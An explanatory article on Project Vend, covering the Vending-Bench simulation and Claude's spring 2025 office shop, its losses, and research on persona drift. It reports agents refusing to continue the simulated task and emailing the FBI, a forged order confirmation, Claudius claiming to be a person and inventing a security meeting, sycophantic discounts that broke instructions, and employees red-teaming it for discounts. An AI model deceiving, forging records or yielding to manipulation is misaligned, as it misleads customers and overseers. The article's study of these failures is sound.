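# Project Vend: Claude's office shop, the newsroom trials, and whether their failures count as AI incidents

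## What Project Vend was, and the simulation it grew from

Project Vend is a trial in which Claude, an AI model, runs a small shop. It began in spring 2025 in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text and responds to text by writing text. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, with instructions to make a profit. People did the physical work, such as filling the fridge. The customers were Anthropic employees, who paid real money.

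Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a small company that tests how AI models behave when they work on their own for long periods. According to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, Lukas Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded it in 2023 as Vectorview. Axel Backlund joined later as a co-founder. The company's main customers are AI companies. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, an entry in the start-up investor's directory, gives the company's slogan as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", meaning businesses in which no person signs off the AI's decisions. The company calls safety through human sign-off a mirage and tests other safeguards in its own businesses.

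The shop grew out of a simulation that Backlund and Petersson published in February 2025. The first phase ran for about a month and lost money, and for a day the AI claimed to be a person. By late August, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, with more than $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). A second phase at Anthropic used newer models and better tools, expanded to New York and London, and largely ended the loss-making weeks. Anthropic also gave Wall Street Journal reporters access to the AI shopkeeper, and they got free goods from it.

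In 2026 Andon Labs opened businesses to the public. The first was Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with an AI manager named Luna, which Axios covered in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). A café in Stockholm followed, which Willison described in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Journalists at Fortune tried to trick another of the company's agents before a conference in June, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). In August Luna fired a worker who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts, as Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). The latest report on the shop, from September, is Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relayed a local reporter's account that the store had no customers and was losing money fast.

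### Terms, and the question of findings and incidents

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps by using tools such as search, messaging and ordering. A chatbot can tell a shopkeeper how much cola to order, but an agent can look up last week's sales, email a wholesaler, wait for the delivery and change the price. The simplest agent runs a model in a loop. The model reads its task and what has happened so far, calls a tool, then reads the result and calls the next one. Anthropic nicknamed the agent in its shop Claudius to tell it apart from ordinary uses of Claude.

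Scaffolding means the instructions, tools, records and procedures that people build around a model so that it can do a job. For example, Anthropic gave Claudius a stock list showing the purchase price of every item in the second phase, so that it would be less likely to sell below cost, according to the company's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025).

A model's context window is the limited amount of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), that it can take into account at one time. A month of orders, receipts and customer messages does not fit, so a shopkeeping agent has to keep notes. It can't use a price it agreed to three weeks ago unless it wrote the price down and looks it up.

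A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, Claudius for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, according to Anthropic's first report on the shop, *Project Vend* (June 2025).

Red teaming is trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. In a shop, it can be as simple as making up a reason to ask for a discount. Most of the early customers worked in the technology industry and did this for fun. Andon Labs usually saw several attempts a day at every machine. It welcomed them as crowdsourced safety testing but acknowledged that they made the trials somewhat less realistic.

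That habit makes the shops hard to classify. If an agent gives away its stock in a laboratory test, nobody loses anything, and the failure is a finding, a result that the test was set up to produce. The same failure in a working business costs the owner money, which makes it an incident, something that went wrong in use and caused harm. Project Vend was both a test and a working shop, with real money and real customers, so its failures could be findings, incidents, or both.

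Events that stop short of harm can be hazards or near misses. A hazard is a situation that could plausibly have led to harm but did not, such as an agent holding a payment card with no spending limit. A near miss is a particular mishap that was already under way when something stopped it. For example, one of Andon Labs' agents wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asking about licensing its algorithms, because a customer had pretended to have a budget of a million dollars. A human reviewer blocked the email before it went out. This near miss was minor, since the worst likely result was confusion at the university.

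The organisers used the language of both experiments and incidents. Anthropic called Project Vend an experiment and wrote up the failures as lessons. Two months later, in the introduction to its account of machines of the same kind, Andon Labs promised readers "safety incidents" and said it aimed to expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm.

### Vending-Bench, February 2025

The earlier simulation raises no such difficulty. It had no real customers or money, so every failure in it was a research finding. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Backlund said that Andon Labs had already done unpublished work for Anthropic, testing models for dangerous capabilities. Andon Labs then wanted a public test of how well an agent could run a business, and picked the simplest business its founders could think of.

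Backlund and Petersson (2025) began *Vending-Bench* with the question of why language models that could answer questions at the level of people with doctorates were not doing the work of remote employees. One proposed explanation was that the models lacked long-term coherence, the ability to keep hold of a task over a long period. Running a vending machine is a suitable test because each step is easy, so if an agent can place an order at first but can't months later, the difficulty of the step isn't the reason. The test also had a safety purpose. In many scenarios in which an AI becomes dangerous, it first has to acquire money. Backlund and Petersson wanted to measure that ability, though they acknowledged that developers might use such a test to improve it.

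The agent began with $500 and paid $2 a day to keep its machine in place. The machine had twelve slots, half for small items and half for large ones. The agent could read and write emails, research products with a search engine, and check its storeroom and bank balance. For physical tasks, it had to instruct a sub-agent, which stood in for a person visiting the machine and could stock the slots, collect the cash, change the prices and count what was left. The main agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. To make up for that, it had a scratchpad and two searchable stores for notes, all with no set size limit.

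Each tool use moved the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. Another tool skipped to the next morning, when the agent received its sales figures and any new mail. To buy stock, the agent had to find real wholesalers through the search engine and email them. The emails never reached the wholesalers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the replies using information from an online search about the company. An order counted only if it named the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge. The goods arrived some days later, and the agent received an email saying so.

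The customers were a formula. For each product GPT-4o supplied a normal price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is a number for how strongly sales react to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10 per cent above normal costs the machine roughly 20 per cent of its sales. The program then calculated, once a day:

sales = normal sales × price effect × season and weekday × weather × variety, plus random noise

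The variety factor rewarded a good range of products and cut sales by at most half if the range was excessive. Sales could not exceed the stock in the machine. No one in the simulation could ask for a refund, haggle or lie.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours and used about 25 million tokens. The score was the agent's final net worth: cash in the bank, cash still in the machine, and unsold goods at their wholesale price. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played the agent's part through a chat window for five hours.

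The results of the five highest scorers, as Backlund and Petersson give them, were these:

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold | Day on which sales stopped (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 86 |
| Human, one run | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 35 |
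| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 71 |

Claude's mean is more than two and a half times the human's score, and in its best run it managed the business well. It tracked each product's remaining units and average daily sales, and it worked out that weekends sold better, which the human player never noticed. But its runs varied widely. Claude finished above its starting $500 in only three of five runs, and in its worst run it sold nothing. o3-mini made money in four of its five runs. Its narrow lead over the human means little, since the human's run covered only 67 simulated days and o3-mini on average kept selling for longer than that. With only one human run, it is also unclear how much human results would vary. The player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they repeated the task, which is plausible but is one person's estimate.

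These scores are all out of date. Backlund said on the podcast that current models last the full simulated year every time. By then, Andon Labs had replaced the test with a harder one that adds, among other things, adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The failures are still relevant because similar ones turned up in the real shop.

### How a run collapsed

Most collapses began when the agent misunderstood a delivery date. After placing an order, it received an email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to put them in the machine. In the simulation, goods could arrive later in the day, and the sub-agent reported an error if they weren't there yet. The agent could have resolved this by checking again in the afternoon.

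In its shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not check again. It had also misread the rules, and wrote as if ten days without a sale would end the business, when the condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It still had nearly all its money. At message 190 it searched the web for emergency procedures and a way to reach a chief executive. Three messages later it emailed an "Executive Team", which did not exist, to say that the business was about to fail. At message 245 it sent all concerned a final notice that the business was closing.

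The simulation had no way to close a business, so it charged the next $2 fee as usual. Claude now treated the fee as a crime. In message 311, it protested to "All Departments" about unauthorised charges after termination. In message 359, it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI never received the message because the email system was part of the simulation, and Petersson later pointed out that nobody had programmed a reply from the FBI.

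Whenever the model stopped using its tools, the program sent it the same reminder to continue its mission. At message 391 Claude refused, saying that the business was dead and the matter now belonged to law enforcement. Its next replies were written as official records. One imitated an entry in a federal crime database and listed $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack". The second figure matches the net worth of Claude's worst run in the table. Another reply declared, in the name of the laws of physics, that the business could not exist. The reminders continued for hundreds more messages, and the last reply, at message 1,076, was blank.

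Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but then failed in different ways. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing the names of its tools as text instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, accused a supplier of keeping its money although the goods had arrived. It emailed the supplier daily ultimatums, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50. Models rarely recovered, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did after declaring its business a failure and producing hundreds of useless replies. While narrating its own despair as a short story, it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

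Backlund and Petersson rightly put "stressed" in quotation marks when they describe Claude's state. The traces are text, and they show a model continuing an alarmed correspondence in the same style. One of the podcast's hosts suggested a mechanism that fits this, in which the model tries to quit but $2 keeps disappearing, until the record it is working from contains little else.

### Whether a full context window was the cause

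Language models often do worse with more text to read, so Backlund and Petersson also tested whether the agents declined simply because the window filled up, whatever it contained. They concluded that the length of the input could not by itself explain the decline. For each of nine models, they compared the average day on which the 30,000-token memory was full with the average day on which sales stopped. If a full memory broke the agents, the two dates should be close together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was full on day 51, but its sales continued until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its memory filled. Across the nine models, the correlation between the dates was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

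The conclusion is sound, but the correlation does little to support it. The correlation is based on only nine averages and depends heavily on one of them. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its memory until day 111. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. Even that correlation would not prove that full memories cause collapses, because a model that sends few messages per simulated day will reach both dates late. The individual models are better evidence that a full context window isn't the cause, especially Claude, which kept selling for another 51 days after its memory filled.

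Length may still have contributed. In a side experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse than agents with a smaller one. In the podcast, more than a year later, Backlund said that almost the main lesson of the first Vending-Bench was that models crashed when their context windows were very full. His paper does not support so strong a claim, but it does document the trigger well, which was a wrong belief about a delivery that the agent never went back to check.

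### From the simulation to a real shop

Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs chooses its projects partly by asking what would be fun, and that a real vending machine sounded fun and possibly useful to science. People would probably have vandalised the machine in a public place, so the founders asked their contacts at Anthropic, who offered them space in the office. Backlund and Petersson reused almost all of the Vending-Bench code and replaced the simulated parts, such as the sales formula. The first version took them about three days.

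They expected the agent to behave much as it had in the simulation, studying which snacks sold and adjusting the selection. But the swap had replaced a formula with people who could talk to the shopkeeper. Petersson told PYMNTS, for its article *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, that this was the biggest reason the real shop did worse. The headline's comparison is looser than it sounds, because it sets the average of five simulated runs by one Claude model against a single real shop run by a later model, and two of the five simulated runs also failed to make money. Petersson's argument for live trials doesn't depend on that comparison. He said that safety measures have to work on real customers, and that only a deployment among them can test this.

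Anthropic's reasons were mainly economic. An AI model's value to a business depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without human intervention, and Anthropic wanted to test this outside a simulation. It called a physical shop "a logical next step" after Vending-Bench. An office vending business is simple enough that a model that failed at it would not be ready to manage anything larger. Success would suggest that new kinds of business were possible and that people might lose jobs. In December, with most of a year's experience of the shop, Anthropic added that simulations "only get you so far" and that it had set up the project partly to encounter situations nobody had thought to simulate.

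## The first shop in Anthropic's office, spring 2025: how it lost money

The first shop was a small refrigerator in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office, with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The employees' fridge, which had free drinks, stood next to it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month, and Anthropic published its account on 27 June 2025.

Claudius worked from a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any messages. In it, Anthropic told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The prompt also included its starting balance, its email address, and the addresses of the machine and the storeroom. Because a slot held about ten products and the storeroom about thirty of each, Anthropic told Claudius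 not to order much more than that. It also told Claudius to be concise. The published part of the prompt contains no minimum profit margin, no rule about discounts, and no warning that customers might try to trick Claudius.

Claudius had tools to search the web for products, email wholesalers and Andon Labs, and keep notes on matters such as the current balance and expected cash flow. It took customers' requests and complaints on Slack, the office messaging system, and could change prices in the checkout system. Anthropic let Claudius choose what to sell and told it that it could go beyond ordinary office snacks and drinks.

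Andon Labs' founders had not designed the shop for special orders. They told Latent Space that employees placed them anyway, so Claudius got an account on the payment app Venmo to collect the money. Most of the pricing problems involved these orders.

### What was real and what was staged

The customers, goods and money were real, and the search tool returned real web pages, but the email system was staged. It could not send anything to the outside world. When Claudius wrote to a wholesaler, Andon Labs received the message and played the wholesaler's part, and nobody told Claudius about this arrangement. Anthropic also admitted to a smaller deception, in which Claudius believed it was emailing people when it was using Slack.

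Andon Labs' employees occasionally came to the office to restock the fridge. According to the system prompt, they charged by the hour for this but answered questions for free. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes Anthropic's diagram of the arrangement, in which retailers delivered the products and Andon Labs handled the stock. Claudius chose what to buy, but its orders went through people. Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker report *What Is Claude?* calls this a precaution that turned out to be justified. The practice continued as the shop grew. In November 2025, CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* described people reviewing the agent's purchase requests and stepping in when it got stuck.

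Because the suppliers were stand-ins, as in Vending-Bench, the trial could not test whether Claudius could tell if an unknown supplier was honest, or whether it would send foolish emails to strangers. Nearly all the losses came from its dealings with customers.

### What Claudius did well

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also kept track of its stock and reordered when products ran low. Many models in Vending-Bench had failed to keep this up for long.

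Claudius also acted on customers' suggestions. After one employee suggested taking advance orders for unusual items instead of just responding to requests for what to stock, Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack. Taking advance orders is sensible for a shop with one small fridge, because it avoids buying goods that nobody wants. But the idea came from a customer, as did most of the shop's changes of direction, and Claudius was about as receptive to bad ideas as to good ones.

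Claudius did refuse requests that looked dangerous or illegal, though it rarely refused ones that were merely bad for business. Employees began trying to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and it would not supply sensitive items or explain how to make dangerous substances. Daniel Freeman, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that it turned down requests for methamphetamine. Lewis-Kraus reports that it also refused requests for Everclear, a very strong grain alcohol, and answered an inquiry about broadswords and flails by saying that medieval weapons did not suit a vending machine.

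### Missed sales and fixed prices

One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. A six-pack costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions. Accepting the offer would have earned the shop up to $85 before delivery costs, more than a third of its total loss that month.

Claudius rarely adjusted prices to demand. It raised a price for that reason only once, increasing Sumo Citrus, a popular variety of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It would have had to sell 189 of them for the extra 45 cents each to match the profit it passed up on the Irn-Bru.

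Claudius also sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to the fridge where employees could get the same drink for free. When a customer pointed this out, Claudius kept selling it at the same price. Lowering the price would hardly have helped against a free alternative. It would have been better to use the space for another product, which Claudius had full authority to do.

These mistakes only cost the shop income it could have had, while the discounts and the metal cubes directly reduced its balance.

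### Discounts on request

Employees talked Claudius into issuing discount codes over Slack. It then let many other people use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some goods away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Kevin Troy, a member of the Anthropic team that ran the project, told TIME that customers often won discounts by arguing that it was unfair for a colleague to have a code when they did not.

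Lewis-Kraus reports that employees made up their own discount codes and that Claudius honoured them, including one for 100 per cent off. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's red team, told CBS News that a member of the team had tricked the agent out of $200 by saying that it had already promised a discount. CBS News doesn't say when this happened, so the $200 may not be part of the first month's loss. The trick works well on an agent that can check its past promises only in its notes.

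The most damaging policy was a standing discount of 25 per cent for Anthropic employees. One of them objected that employees made up 99 per cent of the customers. The arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose an item has a list price of $10 and costs the shop $8, which is a margin of 20 per cent. Employees pay $7.50 and everyone else pays $10. If all customers buy equally often and every employee claims the discount, the average sale brings in:

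0.99 × $7.50 + 0.01 × $10.00 = $7.525

Average revenue has fallen by 24.75 per cent, and the shop now loses about 48 cents on each item, so selling more increases the loss. An item with a better margin still makes a profit after the discount, but a much smaller one. If the item costs the shop $6, the average profit falls from $4 to about $1.53, and the shop has to sell 2.6 times as many to earn what it did before.

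A shop can offer such a discount safely if it first raises its list prices by about a third, as some retailers do, but then employees pay the old price and save nothing. A discount for one group makes business sense when another group pays full price, and almost none of this shop's customers did.

Claudius agreed with the objection. It began its reply with "You make an excellent point!" and said that having so many employees among its customers brought both opportunities and challenges. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and get rid of discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

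### The tungsten cubes and the total loss

The demand for metal began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a metal so dense that even a small block is surprisingly heavy. Others made similar requests, and Claudius began selling what it called "specialty metal items". It ordered about 40 tungsten cubes and sold most of them at a loss, according to TIME, and employees now use them as paperweights.

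The cubes could have been very profitable, because customers wanted a novelty and had no nearby shop to compare prices with. But Claudius quoted prices without checking what the metal cost. Once it had made an offer below cost, it had to either withdraw the offer or lose money on every cube it delivered. It could have prevented this by using its web search tool to look up the price of a cube before answering.

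Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net value over time. According to Sherry's *An AI Ran a Vending Machine for a Month*, an article for the business magazine Inc., the chart shows the value falling from roughly $1,000 on 13 March 2025 to around $770 on 17 April. TIME, which had early access to the research, puts the final figure at just under $800. The shop therefore lost about $200 to $230, or 20 to 23 per cent of its starting money, in five weeks.

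The Decoder describes the shop's value declining after the purchase of the cubes, recovering briefly and then dropping sharply as Claudius tried to boost sales. Lewis-Kraus writes that an accidental fire sale of cubes reduced the shop's net worth by 17 per cent on a single day in April. If the shop was worth between $900 and $1,000 that morning, it lost between $153 and $170 that day, at least two thirds of the month's loss.

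Anthropic attributes the steepest drop in the shop's net worth to buying the cubes, and Lewis-Kraus attributes it to selling them. The difference may only be one of bookkeeping. If the shop had valued its stock at wholesale prices, as Vending-Bench did, buying the cubes would have exchanged cash for stock of equal value and left its net worth unchanged. A drop at the time of purchase suggests that the cubes were valued on the chart at less than Claudius had paid for them, perhaps at the prices it had already promised. Either way, the shop lost money because Claudius priced the cubes below cost.

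Claudius never came close to bankruptcy, so the month did not test what it would do with an empty account. Anthropic's report gives no figures for total sales, the cost of running the model or the hours Andon Labs worked. The shop cost more than $230 if the model and that labor are counted.

Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude could run a shop at a profit, and these failures showed that it could not. They are weak candidates for AI incidents, even though the money was real, because the organisers had put up the starting balance knowing they might lose it, and the people who gained from the discounts were employees of the company that ran the trial. The failure in this phase that could most easily have cost a customer money was the invented payment account.

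### Anthropic's diagnosis

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius if it were going into the office vending business. It blamed most of the mistakes on the conditions in which the model worked and expected better scaffolding to fix many of them.

Anthropic mainly suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant customers' requests. Petersson gave Latent Space the same explanation, saying that Andon Labs had wanted an entrepreneur that would wait to see whether, say, five other people wanted a new product, but got an assistant that ordered it when one customer asked. To counter this, Anthropic proposed giving the model firmer instructions and having it regularly review how the business was doing.

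Anthropic also thought the tools were inadequate. It suggested better search tools and a customer relationship management system, a database of a business's dealings with each customer. An agent could use it to check whether it had promised someone a discount. Anthropic named learning and memory as substantial problems too. In the longer run, it suggested reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, in this case sound business decisions.

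Helpfulness explains the discounts and the underpriced cubes well, but not the response to the Irn-Bru offer. A shopkeeper that wanted mainly to please would have ordered the six-pack at once, and the customer would gladly have paid. Claudius instead noted the request and waited, which was nearly the answer Petersson wanted from an entrepreneur, in the one case where the price made waiting foolish. Helpfulness also doesn't explain why Claudius ignored a customer's advice about the Coke Zero. These mistakes look more like a failure to consider profit at all, whether the customer was asking for a favour or offering one.

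Claudius may have gone back to offering discounts because it lost track of its plan once the discussion dropped out of its context window. Or it may still have had the plan available and given in to the next customer anyway. Better memory would fix the problem only in the first case.

Andon Labs' later experience supports the second explanation, at least in part. In its August report on seven machines, the company wrote that its agents often gave discounts that their instructions explicitly forbade. An agent always has its instructions in front of it, so forgetting is a poor explanation. The company called all its agents "very sycophantic", meaning they flattered and gave way to the people they dealt with. It sent them a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals, much as Anthropic had proposed, and its staff regularly intervened, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit.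 Reminders did help when a person steered an agent back to whether it could afford its plans, but that requires someone to watch the agents.

One of those agents, running on the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, made mistakes that had little to do with tools. During a "Happy Hour" promotion, it agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and offered another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Andon Labs blamed poor general reasoning as well as the agent's eagerness to please, and said a human would never make such a mistake.

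### The forecast of AI middle managers, and the sceptics

Anthropic concluded from the shop, which had lost a fifth of its money, that AI middle managers are "plausibly on the horizon". It acknowledged that this might seem counterintuitive, but reasoned that many of the failures looked fixable and that models were quickly improving, both in general and at handling long records. Businesses could adopt an imperfect AI manager if it matched human performance at a lower cost in some cases. Claude already had roughly this job in the shop, deciding what to order and stock while people carried out its decisions.

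The forecast came while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning that AI could eliminate nearly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. TIME presented the shop as a test of that warning and concluded that AI would not take its readers' jobs just yet.

Two writers for the technology site Futurism judged the trial more harshly. Al-Sibai disputed Anthropic's remark that Claudius had been close to success and thought the trial showed how bad AI is at managing things in the real world. Landymore, in *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known* (2026), compared the task to running a lemonade stand and called the result a disaster. Part of Landymore's evidence is a mouldering bag of potatoes that Lewis-Kraus saw in the fridge, but Lewis-Kraus first visited in May, after the month on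 Anthropic's chart had ended.

The sceptics have a strong point that the task was easy. In August, Backlund said in *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that any adult could run a vending machine, and that a simple program could do it by tracking what sells and reordering automatically. An ordinary machine charges everyone the price on the label, and appeals to fairness can't change it. On cubes and discounts, Claudius did worse than a machine with no intelligence would have. Unlike an ordinary machine, it could find Dutch chocolate milk on request, but it didn't charge enough for that service.

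The shop's finances partly support Anthropic's phrase "close to success." The shop ended with a value of $770. Making the $85 available on the Irn-Bru and avoiding the worst day of cube losses, about $150, would have brought it back to roughly $1,000, its break-even point. But this assumes that the two mistakes were isolated, and the discounts suggest they weren't. Employees tested the shopkeeper constantly, and it gave way so easily that it would probably have lost the money some other way.

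Retail Systems, a trade publication, granted that the critics had made valid points but argued that new vending technology always needs extensive trial and error. That is a fair defence of running the experiment, though it doesn't show that the next attempt will succeed.

The trial did little to support the forecast on Anthropic's own terms, human performance and cost. No person ran the same shop for the same customers, and a human shopkeeper might well have struggled too with a few hundred colleagues who found it funny to order tungsten. Without the running costs, nobody can say whether Claudius was cheaper than a part-time employee. The trial does support the narrower claim that Claude could already do many of the separate jobs in a small shop but could not be trusted to set its prices. By the time Anthropic published the results, Andon Labs had given Claudius more advanced tools for a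 second attempt.

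## Invented facts and the day the agent claimed to be a person

For a time, Claudius told customers to send money to a Venmo account it had made up, although it had a real one for special orders.

Anthropic's June report described this mistake in one sentence. It did not say how long Claudius gave out the wrong details, how many customers received them, whether anyone lost a payment, or whether the invented account name belonged to a stranger. If it did, any payment sent to that name would have gone to the stranger instead of failing.

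Lewis-Kraus instead writes that Claudius itself made payments to the invented account, which contributed to the shop's cash-flow problems. Anthropic's version is more likely, because its list of Claudius's tools includes none for sending money. Backlund also told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent's bank account was only an entry in Andon Labs' database. Still, misdirected customer payments would also have left the shop short of cash, so Lewis-Kraus may have heard a garbled version of a real loss.

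The mistake was a small operational incident if a customer lost money, or a near miss if a customer tried to pay and the payment failed. Anthropic did not report whether either happened. In the second phase, it gave Claudius a tool for creating payment links. The stated purpose was to collect money before ordering, but a link also means the model doesn't have to write out an account name.

Backlund described other inventions on the podcast. Claudius once mentioned a friend it had met at an international snack conference. When employees suggested inviting the friend to speak at the office, it replied that they had only chatted briefly and it wouldn't feel comfortable asking. An agent also told a customer that an order was on its way before it had contacted the supplier. When Andon Labs asked for the order confirmation, the agent emailed itself a forged one and forwarded it. Backlund found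 it hard to tell deception from forgetfulness or hallucination in such cases, though he conceded that the forgery looked like deception. In both cases, the agent defended a false statement with another, as it did on a larger scale at the end of March.

### 31 March to 1 April 2025

On the afternoon of 31 March, about two and a half weeks after the shop opened, Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody by that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius's replies turned hostile, and it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

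Backlund's messages had contributed to the quarrel. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had been answering Claudius very briefly, while it wrote to him in formal business English. Claudius complained that his manner was unprofessional and declared its agreement with Andon Labs over. According to Lewis-Kraus, customers had been complaining about unfulfilled orders, and Claudius reported an Andon Labs employee to the company's management. It said it had also phoned the main office to complain. Backlund replied that it had hallucinated the call and that Andon Labs had no main office. Claudius then said it had been there in person to sign their contract, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, which is the family's home address in *The Simpsons*.

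By the morning of 1 April, Claudius was also telling customers that it was a person. It promised to deliver their orders itself, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie", as The Decoder quotes it. Petersson remembered it giving a time of 11:30 a.m. Graham told CBS News that when an employee asked about an order, Claudius replied that they should come down to the eighth floor and look for the blazer and tie. CBS News presented this as an example of Claudius still hallucinating in November, but the clothes match so closely that Graham was almost certainly describing the same episode.

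Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry a parcel. Claudius insisted it was a real person, then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. The emails didn't arrive because the email system was staged.

Claudius eventually explained its claim to be a person as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic wrote that Claudius realised it was April Fool's Day. In Petersson's account, someone who had become very uncomfortable first asked whether this was an April Fool's joke. Claudius's notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, where Anthropic's security staff told Claudius that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person, as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees, apologised to customers and went back to running the shop, no longer claiming to be a person.

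Petersson said the strange behaviour lasted more than 36 hours and kept getting worse until it stopped. If it began in the early afternoon of 31 March, it continued until at least the early hours of 2 April, slightly longer than Anthropic's dates suggest.

Anthropic said it did not understand what had triggered the confusion and was not entirely sure how Claudius had recovered. In November, when asked how Claudius came to think it wore a blazer and tie, Graham answered, "we just genuinely don't know". Anthropic mentioned the episode again in its December report but offered no cause.

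### Was it an April Fool's joke after all?

Anthropic wrote that no part of the episode was a joke, and Petersson said that Andon Labs had not staged it. The timing also suggests that it wasn't an unprompted prank by the model, although a model could produce one because its training text contains plenty of odd behaviour dated 1 April. The trouble began the afternoon before, with an ordinary false statement about restocking. During the exchanges that followed overnight, Claudius claimed to have visited Andon Labs. It offered the joke as an excuse only late in the episode.

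The coincidence is also less striking than it looks. Anthropic's chart of the shop's finances covers 36 days, and a two-day episode starting on a random one of those days would have had a 2 in 36 chance (about 6 per cent) of including 1 April.

### A long record and a drifting persona

Anthropic took the episode as a sign of how unpredictable models are in long-context settings. The simplest version of this explanation, that Claudius's context window had filled up, can't account for the timing if the shop kept the simulation's design, in which the model saw only the most recent text. The window would then have been full well before 31 March and stayed full during the normal weeks that followed. The content of the window might still explain why the confusion began and ended when it did.

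Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a model's gradual departure from its assigned character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one proposed mechanism, in which the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text the model reads as a conversation grows, so the model gives it less weight. The paper cites 2024 work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation.

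In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied drift inside three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. They then subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the model's normal assistant behaviour, and named the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

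They then had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. The models stayed close to their assistant character when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

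When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models took on other identities more often. Qwen in particular invented human lives. Asked for its name while playing a software debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. This is very similar to Claudius's claims about a blazer and a contract signing, and it shows that a shift in a model's internal state can produce such claims. Whether Claudius underwent such a shift is unknown, because nobody has published measurements of its activations.

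Claudius's conversations also only partly match those in which Lu and colleagues' models drifted. Their models stayed in character when given practical requests, such as Backlund's short messages about restocking. The messages that caused drift included demands that the model reflect on its own nature. The employees' objections on 1 April came close to that, but Claudius had already claimed to have signed a contract in person. Such drift could have made the second day worse, but it doesn't explain the first day well.

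In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied conditions closer to the shop's. They collected 57 long sessions, some with more than 2,000 user messages, in which coding agents had worked for real users. They copied each session at several points and asked the agent in each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They compared the answer with one the same model gave after meaningless filler of equal length. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant.

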